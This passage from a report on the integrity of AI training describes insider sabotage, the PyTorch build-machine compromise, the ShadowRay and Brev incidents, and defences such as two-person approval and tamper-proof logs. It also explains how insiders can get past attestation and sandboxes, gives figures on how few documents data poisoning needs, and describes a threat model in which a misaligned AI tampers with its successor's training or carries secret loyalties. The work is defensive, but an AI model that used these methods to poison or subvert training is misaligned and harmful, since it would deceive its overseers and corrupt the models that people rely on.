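Wang received a prison sentence of five years and ten months and had to pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation. A higher court dismissed his appeal in June 2026. The company had changed its policy but not the permissions on the cluster. Wang used his access for destruction rather than secret tampering, but the same access might have let him change the training data, which would have been much harder to notice.

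### PyTorch: a way in through upstream software

An attacker can also reach a training run through the software it depends on. In August 2023, the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski gained control of machines that build and test PyTorch. They reported this to Meta, which helps maintain the project, and described the attack in January 2024.

PyTorch ran some of its tests on its own machines, known as self-hosted runners. Anyone can propose a change to PyTorch, and testing it means running its code. The project required approval before testing code from first-time contributors, but not from people who had already had a change accepted, however small. The machines also stayed in use from one job to the next, so hostile code could remain and collect the credentials of later jobs.

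The researchers obtained credentials that could have let them alter PyTorch's published releases. A malicious release would have reached developers through the normal download channel, like SolarWinds' update, and a container image built with it would have matched its recorded hash. They only demonstrated the attack and altered no release or model.

SLSA level 3 rules out this kind of carry-over between builds. The remedy is to use a fresh machine for every job, approve all outside code before it runs, and give each job only the credentials it needs.

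### ShadowRay: a way in through the scheduler

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported attacks on Ray, a system for distributing AI work, and named the campaign ShadowRay. Ray accepted new jobs over the network without requiring a password. Its developer, Anyscale, disputed that this was a vulnerability, because it intended Ray to run only inside a closed network. But many users had left their clusters open to the internet.

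Anyone who found such a cluster could submit a job, and the cluster would run their code on the same machines as the owner's work, often with access to the same data and passwords. Attackers didn't need to escape from a container, because the scheduler was designed to run submitted jobs.

Oligo traced the attacks back to September 2023, so they had gone on for about seven months. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the machines and stole credentials for databases and cloud services. In November 2025, Oligo reported a new campaign that spread from one cluster to another by itself. The company counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, far more than in 2024.

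Oligo warned that attackers with this access could tamper with models during training, but reported no confirmed cases. A cluster's owner can prevent the attack by keeping the scheduler off the public internet and requiring a login. SLSA provenance would not help much, because an intruder in the control plane may be able to forge it.

### Brev: a way in through customers' keys

NVIDIA's Brev service gives developers access to GPU machines in the cloud. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that someone had unauthorised access to the platform between 4 and 20 October 2026. The exposed information may have included SSH keys, files that let a person log in to a remote machine without a password.

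A stolen key gives the thief the same rights on that machine as the key's owner. On a machine used for training, this could include editing the code, replacing the data or overwriting a checkpoint. The system would record a normal login. NVIDIA replaced the keys that might have been exposed and updated customers' machines. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the keys, and there is no report of an altered model.

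Replacing the keys blocks future logins with the old ones, but it doesn't undo changes made in the previous 16 days, so a cautious customer would also compare their code, data and checkpoints with hashes stored outside Brev.

### What the known incidents have in common

| Incident | Access gained | Duration | Harm shown | Any model altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Colleagues' training jobs and, allegedly, shared software | Ten days to nearly five months, depending on the account | Disrupted training and wasted resources | Alleged, but not established |
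| Beijing deletion | Another department's models and data | More than 17 hours | 89 terabytes affected | Files deleted, with no report of secret changes |
| PyTorch | Build machines and publishing credentials | A test in August 2023 | None | No |
| ShadowRay | Permission to run jobs on exposed clusters | About seven months, then a second campaign | Mining and stolen credentials | None reported |
| Brev | Possibly keys to customers' machines | 16 days | No known misuse | None reported |

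Outside attackers whose motives are known mostly wanted computing power or credentials. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes similar attacks that Microsoft examined, in which intruders harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency on exposed AI systems. The Brev intruder's aim is unknown, and the two insiders in Beijing had other motives.

The public record probably undercounts successful tampering, though nobody can say by how much. Mining uses a lot of computing power and deleted files are soon missed, but a good backdoor has no such symptoms. Even the alleged ByteDance sabotage, which made training fail every few hours, took months to trace. Companies also have little reason to announce an internal case. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August, and the public learned of it only through rumours in October.

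### Why sandboxes and attestation do little against insiders

In the run described earlier, 5 per cent of the data comes from forums. An engineer whose job includes setting the mixture weights could plant bad examples in the forum data and then raise its share to 10 per cent. The sandbox would let the job read the forum data because it is a declared input. If the job ran in a trusted execution environment, the hardware would correctly sign the new settings. Every check would pass because the engineer is allowed to change the weights.

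Attestation shows that a job matches an expected hash, so an insider who can update both the code and that hash can make any change look legitimate. An administrator who can choose the checkpoint from which a job resumes can do the same.

These tools still reduce the ways an insider can cheat. If a platform blocks remote logins and runs only measured code, an insider has to make changes through an official channel, which leaves a record and lets others object. This helps only if someone else reviews the changes.

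### Four remedies

Two-person approval is the most direct remedy. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg already requires it for most production software. For training, a second person would have to approve the code, data, settings and starting checkpoint before an important run begins, and approve any later changes to them. The Brev intruder with one customer's key could then log in but couldn't alter the run alone. Approval is weaker if the reviewer doesn't understand the change, or if the change is easy to justify, such as a small shift in data proportions.

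Review is also slow. Researchers may change their code many times a day, and if a run fails at night, thousands of GPUs can sit idle until a reviewer wakes up. A company could exempt small experiments and allow emergency changes that alert a second team, as Google does for other software. It would then need a firm rule that no output from an exempt experiment enters a production run without review. According to the colleagues, LlamaGen was damaged through this kind of shared input.

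Short-lived credentials limit how long stolen or forgotten access remains useful. If Wang's login had expired when his department moved, he could not have deleted the files. A key that lasts eight hours is useless to a thief who finds it the next day. Short-lived keys give less protection against an intruder inside the system that issues them, who can take new ones. Training jobs that run for weeks also need a service to renew their credentials, and that service becomes a target.

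Limits on sideloading prevent unapproved changes after the check at the start of a run. The platform can mount the code as read-only and refuse new data unless it has an approved hash. An engineer who needs to change something would save a checkpoint, get the change approved and resume. The pause loses computing time, but anyone reading the record can then see exactly which steps used the old settings and which used the new ones.

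Logs have to be stored where the people they cover cannot edit them. The job can send each entry to a separate system, run by a different team, that accepts additions but not changes. The login records at ByteDance were useful because they still existed when the team needed them, but someone who controlled both the cluster and its logs could have deleted them. Even a perfect log only helps investigators after an incident, and only if somebody reads it.

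### What AI laboratories say they use

A few AI laboratories have described some of these controls. OpenAI said in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that access to sensitive resources, including research model weights, could require approval from several people and expire after a set time. It also required several approvals to deploy new infrastructure code. When Anthropic raised its security standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that access to model weights required authorisation from two people.

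Both companies mainly described protection against theft. A company may require two people to approve a request to copy the weights and still let one engineer change the training data. Google's published system is designed to protect integrity, but it exempts machine-learning code from its usual review before deployment. These descriptions come from the companies themselves and don't show how consistently staff apply the rules to training runs.

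### A threat model for AI integrity

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers who might tamper with advanced models and how. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion can be a political bias, a backdoor that responds to a trigger or, at the extreme, a "secret loyalty", where the model itself plans ways to advance the attacker's interests. Banerjee and Aarne think secret loyalties are the greatest long-term danger, but that the models of the time were not yet capable of them.

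They list four possible attackers. They consider states the most likely, because states have strong motives and large budgets, and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. The fourth is a misaligned AI system that tampers with the training of its successor, a growing concern as companies use models to do AI research. An AI agent with an engineer's permissions raises the same problem as a human insider, and the same approval rules could apply to it.

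Senior executives need particular attention because they can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. A rule that any two people may approve a change gives little protection if one of them employs the other.

The report leaves out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from theft or ransom. That fits ShadowRay, where the attackers had access that might have let them alter models but apparently preferred to mine cryptocurrency.

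### Its technical recommendations

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve new model deployments, dataset changes and updates to the filters that remove harmful data. They also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, logs that nobody can alter, and signed checkpoints. They say companies should test their filters by planting known bad examples and checking that the filters catch them. Different teams should work on different filters so that no single insider knows how to evade them all, though they acknowledge that this slows the work and concentrates knowledge in a few people.

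For finished models, they recommend regularly checking the hash of the weights in use against a known hash, ideally through hardware. For training, they suggest deterministic runs that others can repeat and a saved checkpoint of every step, but acknowledge that storage would be a major problem. Even for a model as small as OPEN-1B, saving every step would take about 1.3 petabytes, compared with about 13 terabytes for saving every 100th step.

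### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence that data poisoning is a threat comes from experiments. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At about 1,150 tokens each, those documents total roughly 287,000 tokens. If a filter removed 99.9 per cent of malicious documents, an attacker would have to plant a thousand times as many, or about 287 million tokens. That would still be only 0.00029 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

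The calculation assumes that the result for 13 billion parameters also holds for a model with 5 trillion, which the experiments did not test. It also assumes that the filter catches each document with the same probability. A real attacker might do better by studying the filter, or worse if the planted pages resemble one another and the filter catches them all.

The researchers' main real-world example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. This shows that an outsider can influence training through public data, but not that anyone has secretly altered a model from inside a company. The researchers relied on their own judgement to rank attackers, and they give no measurements of how well approval rules or protected logs work in practice.

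They may also be too confident about direct changes to weights, which they rate as a lower priority because random noise makes the loss jump and deleted weights are easy to see. That is true of crude damage, but a targeted edit like the one in Stealthium's test might barely affect the average loss. And if ByteDance's former employees are right, noise in a supporting model went unrecognised until someone replaced the file.

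The report also sets aside attacks that slow a company down by adding faults to its training systems, though it calls them "quite plausible". ByteDance accused Tian of roughly this. It is also unclear whether US computer-crime law covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold. Banerjee and Aarne know of no US court that has tested the question.
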